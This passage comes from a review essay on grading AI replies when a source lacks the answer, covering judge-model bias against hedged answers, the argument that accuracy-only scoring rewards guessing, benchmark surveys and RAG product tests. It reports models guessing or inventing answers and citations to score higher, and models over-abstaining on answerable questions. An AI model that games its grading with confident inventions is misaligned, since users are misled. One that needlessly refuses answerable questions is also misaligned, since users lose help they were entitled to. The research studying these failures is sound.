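Judges also miss unsupported claims when they have the document. Jacovi and colleagues compared their judges with human labels on about 400 replies, using the best prompt they found for each judge. GPT-4o passed 32% of the replies that people had marked as unsupported, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56%. These models date from 2024, and newer judges may be more careful. At these error rates, a reply that invents a designer would often get the same mark as one that accurately reports that the record lists none.

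### Rubrics that separate accurate reports from needless refusals

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the grade depend on what the source contains. It tests judge models on pairs of artificial conversations about the same documents. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw in one turn, and the other has none. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the turn with the flaw and names the type of flaw from a list of seven.

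Two of the seven concern missing information. A "fabricated answer" is a confident invention in response to a question the source can't answer. An "unnecessary refusal" cites insufficient information when the source does have the answer. In a pair built around a fabricated answer, both conversations include a question the source doesn't cover, and in the better one the model states the limits of its information. A judge that always prefers an answer to an abstention would pick the wrong conversation.

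Tang and colleagues tested 21 judges on conversations about machine learning, biomedicine and finance, and found large differences between the judges. Weaker judges tended to name the same type of flaw repeatedly instead of telling the types apart. Rewriting the instructions for one mid-ranked judge did not close the gap. So a rubric that distinguishes accurate reports of silence from needless refusals also needs a judge that can apply it. The overall ratings combine results for all seven flaws, so a high-ranked judge may still be poor at recognizing needless refusals.

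### How judges treat hedged answers

A judge may also mark a reply down for sounding unsure, even when its answer is correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by changing how confident a reply sounded while keeping its answer the same. It used 2,000 replies to factual questions, half from GPT-4 and half from Newbing, which people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each reply once to add confidence ("I am confident that…") and once to add doubt ("I'm not sure, but…"), and people checked and corrected the rewrites. The judges saw the question, the answer key and the reply, but no source.

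The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict on GPT-4's answers.

| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain | Right answers accepted: hedged | Wrong answers rejected: plain | Wrong answers rejected: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
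| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Hedging made four of the five judges stricter with both right and wrong answers, while GPT-4-turbo became slightly more lenient. Llama-3-8B changed most, rejecting more than half of the correct answers when they were hedged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct answers fell by 19 percentage points. Confident wording had a smaller effect, lowering GPT-4o's rate by 1.5 points.

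The hedges barely affected how accurately people graded. Nine annotators graded a sample of 100 replies, with three people assigned to each version. They were accurate 87.3% of the time on the plain replies and 87.0% on the hedged ones. The lower marks therefore seem to come from the judge models rather than from a real loss of meaning in the rewritten replies.

The bias can also reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's replies beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's replies alone, they won only 22.8% of the time, even though Llama-3-70B had been fairly steady when grading single answers against a key. Changing the judge's instructions reduced the bias somewhat but did not remove it.

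The newest judge in this experiment dates from 2024, so current judges may behave differently. The 2026 tests by Tang and colleagues don't show whether they do, because their "evasion" flaw combines hedging with leaving out the facts a user needs. The 2024 experiment also did not cover reward models, which score replies during training, so its percentages may not apply to them.

All of the hedged replies contained an answer, so they are closer to partial abstentions than to reports of silence. For example, a reply might say "The record doesn't name a designer, but I think it was Ruth Calloway." The name matches the key, and the first half correctly warns the user that the name didn't come from the record. A judge that penalizes hedging might still score this reply below "Ruth Calloway designed it", which gives no such warning.

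## The argument that answer-only grading teaches guessing

In the invented test of 100 questions, the Guesser got a higher accuracy score than the Reporter by guessing when the text didn't contain the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the tests that developers care about reward guessing in the same way, and that this helps explain why models still guess. They made this argument in a September 2025 preprint and again in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

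The preprint describes a similar pair of imaginary models, one that signals uncertainty correctly and one that always guesses when unsure. The guessing model scores higher on most benchmarks, so developers who aim for high scores will tend to produce models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation for where invented answers come from. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at telling valid statements from invalid ones. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This result concerns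 facts recalled without a source and applies only to a model straight after pretraining. Later training can teach a model to abstain, and the argument about grading is their explanation of why it hasn't solved the problem.

### Why abstaining never gets the best score

The core of the argument is a result that Kalai and colleagues call Observation 1. If a grader scores every reply either 1 or 0 and always scores abstentions 0, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the answer.

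In symbols, R is the set of plausible replies to a question and A is the subset of R that consists of abstentions. The grader g gives reply r the score g(r), which is 1 or 0, and g(r) = 0 for every r in A. The model doesn't know what the answer key contains, so it faces many possible graders. One would give the point to "Ruth Calloway" and another to "Thomas Hale". The model's beliefs assign a probability to each of these graders. The proof has four steps:

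1. Each score is 1 or 0, so the expected score of a reply is the probability that it earns the point: E[g(r)] = Pr[g(r) = 1].
2. For an abstention, that probability is 0.
3. Every possible grader gives the point to at least one reply. The probabilities for all the replies must therefore add up to at least 1: Σ Pr[g(r) = 1] ≥ 1.
4. The set of replies is finite, and a finite list of zeros can't add up to 1. At least one reply therefore has an expected score above 0. That reply isn't an abstention, and it beats every abstention.

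Suppose a model has the silent town record and, from its training, gives Ruth Calloway a 2% chance of being the designer and Thomas Hale 1%, with the rest spread over other names. "Ruth Calloway" has an expected score of 0.02, "Thomas Hale" has 0.01, and "The record doesn't name a designer" has 0. The reply with the highest expected score therefore has a 98% chance of being wrong by the model's own estimate. Reporting the silence would score 0 even if the model assigned a 100% probability to the record naming nobody. If the model gave 1,000 names equal probability, each would have an expected score of 0.001, which is still higher than 0.

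No guess can score lower than an abstention, and at least one has a higher expected score. A guess with no chance of matching the key, such as "Nobody designed it", has an expected score of 0, the same as abstaining.

The result also doesn't require the model to sound confident. A grader that accepts hedged answers would give the point to "The record doesn't name a designer, but my best guess is Ruth Calloway." But exact match would reject that sentence, and some judge models mark down hedged answers, so in practice giving only the name is often safer.

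### How scores can shape models

Observation 1 is about scores. A score affects models only when someone uses it to choose between them or to train them.

Developers constantly try different data, architectures and training methods, and keep the versions that do better on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues describe scores as "effectively optimized" throughout this process. It can produce a model that guesses even if nobody wants one. In one of their closed-book tests, a model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method, because accuracy fell from 49% to 42%.

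The second route is reinforcement learning, which trains the model directly on scores. In one common form, the model writes several replies to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. Suppose a model writes eight replies to the bridge question. One names Ruth Calloway, five give other names, and two report that the record is silent. The Calloway reply scores 1 and the others score 0, for an average of 0.125. Training makes the Calloway reply more likely and the other seven less likely, including the two accurate reports. If no reply names Calloway, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

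Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, describes this problem in training on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. A reply earns a reward only if its number matches the answer key, and declining therefore never earns one. GSM8K is also a public benchmark, so the same scoring rule can influence both how developers train a model and which model they release.

Kalai and colleagues put more weight on developers' choices. In OpenAI's summary of the preprint, they write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. Developers also have other aims. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Ravikumar thinks training for honesty has already narrowed the gap in released models, even though the main benchmarks don't reward it.

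### A survey of ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks to find out how common this kind of grading is. Eight came from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The first lists five tests and the second lists six, with three appearing on both. The other two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, have their own leaderboards.

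| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Writing that must follow set instructions | Program checks each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad math problems | Judge model compares reply with key | None |
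| WildBench | Requests from real users | Judge model with a 10-point scale | Partial |
| BBH | 23 hard reasoning tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition math problems | Judge model compares reply with key | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning problems | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairs to real software | Repair must pass tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from dozens of fields | Multiple choice or judge model | None |

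Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, and even its rubric may rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. Ravikumar checked four older benchmarks, including GSM8K, and found that none rewards abstaining either.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its success rate. Kalai and colleagues explain that this doesn't solve the problem, because a model that invented every answer and gave each one 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

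The survey is small and dates from June 2025, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. It also offers little evidence about tests that come with a source, since none of its ten tests is designed to check whether a model notices that a document lacks the answer. Some document tests do reward this. Ma and colleagues, for example, give full credit for "Not answerable". Kalai and colleagues mention a similar exception, BBQ, a test of social bias on another HELM leaderboard. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim both ran from a bombing, and the model must say which of them probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests can't offset the many headline scores that reward guessing, and they quote a 2025 Stanford report's finding that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled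 to gain traction".

### Two models on the same test

OpenAI's summary of the preprint and the *Nature* article both illustrate the argument by comparing two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a closed-book test of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues first gave figures from OpenAI's report on GPT-5, then ran the test again for the *Nature* article, adding a version that told the models to answer every question. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

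| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, out of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, OpenAI's 2025 figures | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's 2025 figures | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini, *Nature* | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini, *Nature* | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini, told to answer, *Nature* | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to answer, *Nature* | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |

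o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini in both ordinary runs, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers in OpenAI's 2025 figures and nearly four times as many in the *Nature* run. The last two rows suggest that its lead came from guessing rather than knowing more, since GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate when both models had to answer. Compared with its ordinary run, GPT-5-mini then gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions, but accuracy reflects only the increase in right answers.

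Both models date from 2025 and are now old. Neither had a source, so the figures don't show how often they would invent an answer when a document lacks one. The comparison also doesn't show that accuracy scores made o4-mini guess. If anything, by releasing GPT-5-mini, OpenAI showed that a developer can accept a lower score on one well-known test, though the newer model may have done better on others.

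### Why search doesn't remove the incentive

A model that can look up the designer with a search tool has less need to guess, and Kalai and colleagues say that search reduces invented answers. But Observation 1 holds for any language model, including one in a RAG system, and the incentive to guess returns whenever the search finds nothing useful.

If the search returns a page that names Ruth Calloway, the model might be 99% sure of the answer, and giving her name is both honest and the best way to score. If the search returns only the silent record, the chance that her name is right might drop to 2%, but guessing it still has a higher expected score than reporting the silence, which scores 0. Search changes how likely each answer is to be right, but not the score for abstaining. Better search would return only the silent record less often, but it can't find facts that nobody has published.

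Guessing may raise scores more on tests with retrieved text than on questions about a stranger's birthday. Joren and colleagues found that the strongest models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions whose text was insufficient to answer them, probably in large part from memory. At those rates, the Guesser would match the answer key on 7 to 12 of its 20 silent questions instead of 3. The gain would probably be smaller for private documents, such as a company's contracts, because a model is less likely to have learned their contents in training.

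### Where the argument is weaker

Observation 1 in the preprint assumes a test-taker that knows how the grader works and tries to get the highest expected score. Real models don't quite behave this way. When Kalai and colleagues told four leading models the penalty for a wrong answer, the models abstained more as the penalty rose. But at the higher penalties, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

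Smaller models respond even less. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave closed-book questions to 12 versions of small open models. Raising the confidence required to answer from 50% to 90% barely changed how often they abstained. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. These models were reacting to the wording of the prompt, not working out which reply would score best. This counts against the idea that a model guesses because it has calculated the odds. It doesn't rule out the selection route, because developers could still favor a model that habitually guesses without calculating its score.

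Observation 1 establishes only that the reward for guessing is above zero, but its size matters too. Ravikumar notes that a blind guess on a four-option question is worth 0.25 points, while a guess on an open question helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. On a test of 1,000 questions, 200 of them with silent sources, guesses with a 1-in-365 chance of being right would add about half a point to the total. Nobody would notice, because the choice of questions typically moves the total by about 14 points for a model that gets around 750 right. If the guesses matched the key as often as the Guesser's did, 3 times in 20, they would add 30 points. The pressure to guess is therefore strongest on multiple-choice tests and on questions that a model can partly answer from memory.

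The result also assumes that the answer key never counts an abstention as correct. That is natural for a closed-book question such as who designed a bridge, because someone did. When a question is about a source, the key can list "The record doesn't say" as the correct answer whenever the source is silent. Let q be the probability the model gives to the record being silent, and p the probability that its best guess matches the key. Reporting silence then has the higher expected score whenever q is greater than p. A model that is 95% sure the record names nobody should report that, even though the grader gives only ones and zeros. For silent sources, correcting the key can remove the incentive to guess without adding a penalty for wrong answers.

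The hardest part to establish is that grading causes the guessing. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them by experiment. Naboulsi tried to separate them by comparing versions of the same open models before and after the later stages of training, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine that the models had to answer from memory. The share of replies with invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in the later versions, as one would expect if training had rewarded answers that merely look well sourced.

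But Naboulsi had also predicted, before running the study, that the rise would be largest where inventing a citation was most tempting, and it wasn't. The later versions may have invented more citations simply because they were better at following instructions, including requests for citations they couldn't supply. Naboulsi's verdict on whether rewards are to blame is "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

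## The case for rewarding answers, and the problem of answers from memory

Even if answer-focused grading makes models guess, it may be the right way to grade, as long as users gain more from the extra answers than they lose from the false ones. Its defenders can argue that requiring an answer shows which questions each model can answer, that people come to a model for answers, that needless refusals have downsides, and that a true answer helps wherever it came from. Several research groups support at least one of these claims, though they measure errors or abstentions as well as accuracy.

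### Requiring an answer to every question

A model that declines half its questions may know as much as a model that answers them all. If both must answer every question, their scores depend only on what they know, not on how cautious they are. Kalai and colleagues criticize accuracy as a headline score but still see a use for this kind of test. They suggest telling the model, within the question, that only fully correct answers earn credit and that it should make its best guess. In their closed-book SimpleQA runs, GPT-5-mini scored lower than o4-mini under ordinary conditions but slightly higher when both models had to answer.

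This supports telling the model that it is required to answer. If testers give no credit for abstaining but don't tell the model, a cautious model loses points for its caution, and the score again reflects both knowledge and willingness to guess.

The case for rewarding answers is weaker when the source doesn't cover the question. A test about a document is supposed to measure reading, but if it requires an answer that the document doesn't contain, it can only measure memory or luck.

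*Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark for the limits of models' knowledge, has 1,200 questions in four zones. Three zones require an answer. The fourth contains 240 synthetic questions with no single supported answer, so the key is blank and the model should abstain. A model therefore can't do well by always answering or by always declining. The paper cautions that frequent abstention in the fourth zone may reflect how the questions were built and doesn't prove that a model knows its own limits.

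### What users lose when a model declines

Someone who asks who designed a bridge usually wants a name. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a closed-book test, GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, GPT-5-Mini 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 49%. The paper calls this over-abstaining and warns that it can severely limit a model's usefulness.

Other results from the same test show that a model that declines more often doesn't always give fewer correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the right subject on 38.8% of questions. Llama was wrong on 30% and declined the rest, while Gemma was wrong on about 59% and declined fewer than 3%.

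*KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that declines to answer also explains how the user can find reliable information. About the bridge, the model might say, "The record doesn't name a designer, but the county may still have the building contract."

The harm from abstaining is clearest when the model had the information it needed to answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-question test in which an instruction to abstain eliminated unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both models also declined 10% of the answerable questions. That is at most five questions per model, but it shows that an instruction can remove good answers along with bad ones.

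A system can also be right that a source is silent and still fail to give the user information it could have found elsewhere. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of someone asking for the specifications of the server used in a project. A single search may find a project page that contains only the server's ID number, so the system replies "not found" even though the specifications are in another database. Google's solution is a system that keeps searching until it has enough information. A low score for "not found" would encourage developers to add that extra search.

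Estimating when to decline can also be expensive, which matters to a company with many users. Comparing two answers, as Kalai and colleagues did, takes three model calls per question instead of one. Joren and colleagues had open models write 20 replies to each question and then judge 5 times whether the answer was correct. They considered this too expensive for commercial models, so they asked those models to state their confidence instead.

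A system can sometimes detect that a source is silent without generating extra replies. In the August 2026 study by Do Rosario and colleagues, one product declined mainly when its search returned nothing to cite. This rule doesn't help when the search returns a related page that lacks the answer.

### How often memory fills the gap

The strongest evidence that models answer from memory comes from a 2024 study by Joren and colleagues, which assessed whether a text contained enough information separately from whether a model answered correctly. People first labeled 115 pairs of questions and texts by whether the text was sufficient to answer the question, without using the answer key or any model's reply.

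The researchers then looked for an automatic method to reproduce those labels. The best was Gemini 1.5 Pro with written instructions and one worked example. It lists the smaller questions a reader would have to settle, including hidden assumptions and arithmetic, answers each one, and then labels the text 1 or 0. Its labels matched the human labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for a simpler check of whether the key answer appears anywhere in the text.

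They used Gemini to label the texts for 1,452 questions from three public datasets. FreshQA covers facts that change over time, while Musique and HotPotQA include questions that combine several facts. A judge model then compared each reply with the answer key. The table shows how often the tested models were correct when the text was insufficient. The last column covers the 52 questions for which people, not Gemini, had labeled the text insufficient.

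| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotPotQA | Labeled by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 61.4% | 59.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2% | 49.5% | 49.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3% | 40.4% | 38.3% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9% | 10.1% | 37.9% | 9.6% |

A grader that gave credit only for saying that the text is silent would reject all of these correct answers, some of which combined the text with memory. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played on the television series *Married... with Children*. The text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model has to get the names from the text and recall the role from memory. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, count this among the ways insufficient text can still be useful.

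The percentages probably overstate how much memory contributes, because they include lucky guesses and cases in which Gemini wrongly labeled a text insufficient. The much lower figures in the last column come from questions the researchers chose for their difficulty, with texts full of related material. Even so, they show that a model's memory can be much less useful on one set of questions than on another.

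Insufficient text can also make a weak model answer wrongly more often. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no text and to 66.1% when it had insufficient text. Part of that rise may come from harder questions, because the second figure covers only questions whose text was insufficient.

Joren and colleagues reject the simplest remedy, declining whenever the text is insufficient. They call it "heavy-handed" because it would discard correct answers along with wrong ones. Their alternative combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer to predict the risk that the answer is wrong. The system declines if that risk is above a threshold, which a developer could set lower for medicine than for creative writing. Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models answered, this method raised the share answered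 correctly by 2 to 10%, though the sufficiency label added nothing for Gemma on Musique.

Their study also shows how unsettled the right behavior is. They say a model should ideally answer if the text and its own knowledge are together enough, and otherwise abstain or ask for more information. But their prompt told the models to use "only the provided search results", so a model that named the actress's role from memory disobeyed the prompt even though it met their ideal.

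### Eighteen missing answers

Do Rosario and colleagues uploaded their 1,000 web pages to RAG products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, then asked each product their 1,000 questions about public facts three times. For 18 of the questions, the answer was missing from the pages, which gave 54 trials per product. The researchers call these questions canaries because any answer to one is a warning that the product isn't relying on its documents. Three judge models compared each reply with the answer key and weren't shown which product it came from.

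| Product | Accuracy | Declined | Correct when it answered | Missing-answer trials answered | True answers among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini 3 Flash) | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 |
| CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 |

Part of this table supports the case for rewarding answers. On questions the pages covered, the Gemini product gave about 280 more correct answers than CustomGPT.ai's over the three runs, and only 6 more wrong ones. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 289 times on these questions, almost one time in ten. In 258 of those cases its search had returned nothing to cite, so weaker search may explain much of the difference.

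The results on missing answers support the opposite conclusion. Of the Gemini product's 53 answers, 20 were false. A customer used to the product being right 97% of the time would be trusting answers that were right only 62% of the time. The customer couldn't have used retrieved passages as a warning sign, because practically every request to the product had passages attached.

Accuracy barely reflects this problem, because missing answers made up only 1.8% of the questions.

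There are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The researchers worked for CustomGPT.ai, so they had an interest in a test that rewards declining to answer, but their own product didn't come first, and they published their logs so that others can recompute the results. The Google product also ran a smaller, cheaper Flash model because of limits on the researchers' account, so Google's larger models might behave differently.

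The products also received different instructions. The researchers told the OpenAI and Google products to rely on the documents and gave them wording for declining. CustomGPT.ai's product never received the instruction to decline, because its platform doesn't accept a separate instruction with each request. The researchers noticed this only afterward. The difference should have made their product answer more often, yet it declined the most. The Gemini product answered in 53 of the 54 trials despite the instruction to decline.

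Finally, 18 questions are few, and asking each one three times doesn't make them 54 independent questions. The difference between 22.2% and 16.7% is a single question (4 of 18 against 3 of 18), so the study is too small to rank OpenAI's product against CustomGPT.ai's on this measure. The gap between those two and the Gemini product is far too large to dismiss for the same reason.

### How the ranking depends on true answers

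Do Rosario and colleagues also scored the products with penalties. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 2, 4 or 9 points depending on the version of the score. Any answer to a missing-answer question counted as wrong, even if it was true. They applied these scores after the products had answered, so none of the products could adjust to them.

The first three columns of scores below are as published. The last three are recalculated to count true answers from memory as correct.

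| Points lost per wrong answer | OpenAI, published | Gemini, published | CustomGPT.ai, published | OpenAI, truth counts | Gemini, truth counts | CustomGPT.ai, truth counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.929 | 0.938 | 0.844 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.875 | 0.815 | 0.910 | 0.908 | 0.821 |
| 4 | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 | 0.872 | 0.848 | 0.777 |
| 9 | 0.757 | 0.588 | 0.645 | 0.777 | 0.698 | 0.665 |

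In the published scores, OpenAI's product leads at every penalty, and the Gemini product is second at penalties of 1, 2 and 4 but last at 9. If true answers count as correct, the Gemini product leads at 1, nearly ties with OpenAI's at 2, and is second at 4 and 9. It therefore falls to last place only because 33 true answers were treated as wrong. OpenAI's product leads at 4 and 9 under either scoring method.

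Some of these gaps are too small to be reliable. At the published penalty of 4, OpenAI's lead over CustomGPT.ai was statistically significant, but its lead over Gemini narrowly missed the study's threshold. The study found no significant difference between the Gemini and CustomGPT.ai products.

### What should earn credit

The dispute over answers from memory comes down to what a grader should reward when the text is silent and the model's memory is right. A grader could credit only what the source supports, credit any true answer, or credit an answer from memory only if the model labels it. For the bridge question, these rules would give the following marks:

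| Reply | Credit the source | Credit the truth | Credit labeled replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The record doesn't name a designer" | Right | No credit | Right |
| "Ruth Calloway designed it" | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| "Thomas Hale designed it" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| "The record doesn't say; from general knowledge, Ruth Calloway" | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "The record doesn't say; from general knowledge, Thomas Hale" | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right |

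Under the grading used by Do Rosario and colleagues, an answer earns credit only if it comes from the source. They argue that a company buys a RAG product on the understanding that it will answer from the company's documents or admit that it can't, so even a correct answer from memory breaks that understanding. They also see a correct answer from memory as a warning, because a product that answers this way would give false answers about documents the model has never learned. Counting answers from memory as correct would also measure the underlying model's general knowledge, when the buyer wanted to compare retrieval products.

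The case for crediting a correct answer is strongest when the user asked a general question and the system, not the user, chose the text. Someone who asks which role an actress played doesn't care whether the page that the search returned mentions it. If the answer is right, marking it wrong because it isn't on the page makes the score a poor measure of how well the system served that person.

How much this helps depends on how many false answers come with the true ones. The table below counts the answers that models gave when the source was silent. Joren and colleagues' counts come from 52 human-labeled questions. Foo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Singapore government policies and counted partly correct answers as true.

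| Study | Model or product | True answers | Wrong answers | True answers per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Rosario and colleagues | Gemini product | 33 | 20 | 1.7 |
| Do Rosario and colleagues | OpenAI product | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Do Rosario and colleagues | CustomGPT.ai product | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Joren and colleagues | GPT-4o | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Joren and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 21 | 0.2 |
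| Foo and colleagues | GPT-4o, basic prompt, all remaining entries | 64 | 179 | 0.4 |
| Foo and colleagues | GPT-4o, strict prompt, five closest entries | 43 | 87 | 0.5 |

Someone who thinks a false answer does twice as much harm as a true answer does good would want at least two true answers for every false one. Only CustomGPT.ai's product meets that ratio, and it gave only nine answers in total. Someone who weighs the harm and the good equally would accept the Gemini product's answers from memory but not GPT-4o's answers about Singapore policy.

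Foo and colleagues asked 331 questions about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules, each time after removing the entry with the answer. With a basic prompt and all the remaining entries, GPT-4o declined to answer only 27% of the questions. A stricter prompt, which told it to use only the supplied text and abstain if the information was missing, raised this rate to 49%. Supplying only the five most similar entries raised the rate further, to 61%. In every setup with supplied text, 23% to 33% of the answers it still gave were fully or partly correct.

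Checking answers may not catch the false ones. The same researchers asked a Gemini model with web search to judge GPT-4o's answers without the answer key, and it labeled 59% of the mostly incorrect answers as factual. An automatic check could therefore miss many of the errors a policy chatbot makes when it answers from memory, which is a strong reason to credit only answers based on the source in that setting.

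Crediting labeled replies is meant to keep the benefit of memory while telling the user where the answer came from. A grader could give one mark for an accurate statement about the source and another for a true added answer, and would need both the source and the answer key to do so. A model that attached "the record doesn't say" to every answer as a precaution would lose the first mark whenever the record did contain the answer.

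Existing graders aren't well suited to answers labeled as coming from memory. Do Rosario and colleagues had a small model classify every reply as an attempt or an abstention. A labeled answer would either lose points as an attempt or earn nothing as an abstention. Judge models that mark down hedged answers could make the problem worse. It's also unclear whether users would heed the label, and those who ignored it would be as exposed to false answers as before.

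The user's instructions can settle some cases. If someone tells a model to use only the record, naming Ruth Calloway disregards that instruction, even if the name is correct. If they ask a general question and the model happens to retrieve the record, a labeled answer seems better than either silence or an unlabeled name. A single rule would also fit some questions badly because the stakes differ. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit.

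### A test on private documents

Much of the disagreement is about documents that nobody has tested. Because a model can't have learned the contents of contracts, medical records and internal files, do Rosario and colleagues expect that a product that always answers will invent answers about them. They acknowledge that their public questions don't test this. The policy test by Foo and colleagues comes closer, but it drew on real policy sources that GPT-4o may have partly learned in training.

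A better test would use unpublished documents, with their owners' permission. Researchers would first ask each question without any documents, to check that the models didn't already know the answer. They would then ask it twice more, once with the full set of documents and once after removing every passage that supplies the answer, as Foo and colleagues did with single entries. This would let them measure needless refusals when the answer is present and unsupported answers when it is missing, using the same questions. Repeating the procedure with public documents would show how much memory helps.

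All products would need the same instructions. One version could restrict them to the documents, and another could let them use general knowledge if they labeled it. The test would also need far more than 18 questions that the documents don't answer. With 300, a product that answered 20% of them would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, whereas the published interval for CustomGPT.ai's product runs from 9% to 29%.

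If the Gemini product still answered nearly every question that private documents leave unanswered, almost all of those answers would be false, and the argument that a true answer helps wherever it came from would no longer apply. If it declined much more often, that would suggest it answers mainly when it remembers something relevant, and its high answer rate on public questions would be less worrying. The August results suggest the first outcome is more likely. In the 21 missing-answer trials where the Gemini product didn't give a true answer, it declined once and gave a false answer 20 times.

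A further experiment could give people the labeled and unlabeled replies and ask them to make decisions using them. If people checked labeled answers before acting on them, that would be a good reason to credit those replies. If they treated both kinds alike, the label would offer little protection, and crediting only answers drawn from the source would be safer for private documents.

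## The view that models cannot tell when a source is silent

Better grading can help only if a model can tell when a source lacks the answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that it cannot. On their account, the Guesser names a designer because nothing in it registers that the record omits one.

Testing this view is easier if we separate detecting silence from reporting it. A model detects silence if its internal processing differs depending on whether the text contains the answer. It reports silence if its reply states that the answer is missing. A model could detect the gap in the town record and still write "Thomas Hale", or it could write "The record doesn't say" in reply to every question without detecting anything. A model that reports silence only when the answer is missing must be detecting something, but a wrong guess could come from a failure to detect the silence or a failure to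 report it.

### The argument from how models work

Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument concerns transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A transformer must always produce a next word. It can't withhold output, so it never chooses guessing over some alternative.
2. Its word probabilities reflect patterns in its training text. A low probability means that a pattern is rare, and the network can't distinguish a rare pattern from a missing fact.
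3. "I don't know" is therefore one more learned phrase, which appears when a prompt resembles earlier prompts that led to it. Rewarding abstention makes the phrase more common without giving the model a basis for deciding when to use it.
4. Only a separate system with its own store of facts can supply that basis.

The first step is true but proves little, because a network that must always write something can write "The record doesn't name a designer."

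The second step is much weaker when the model has a source. Ackermann and Emanuilov mostly discuss facts about the world, such as the life of an obscure scholar, which a model can't look up in its own network. But to find out whether the town record names a designer, the model only has to compare the question with the record, which it has in front of it.

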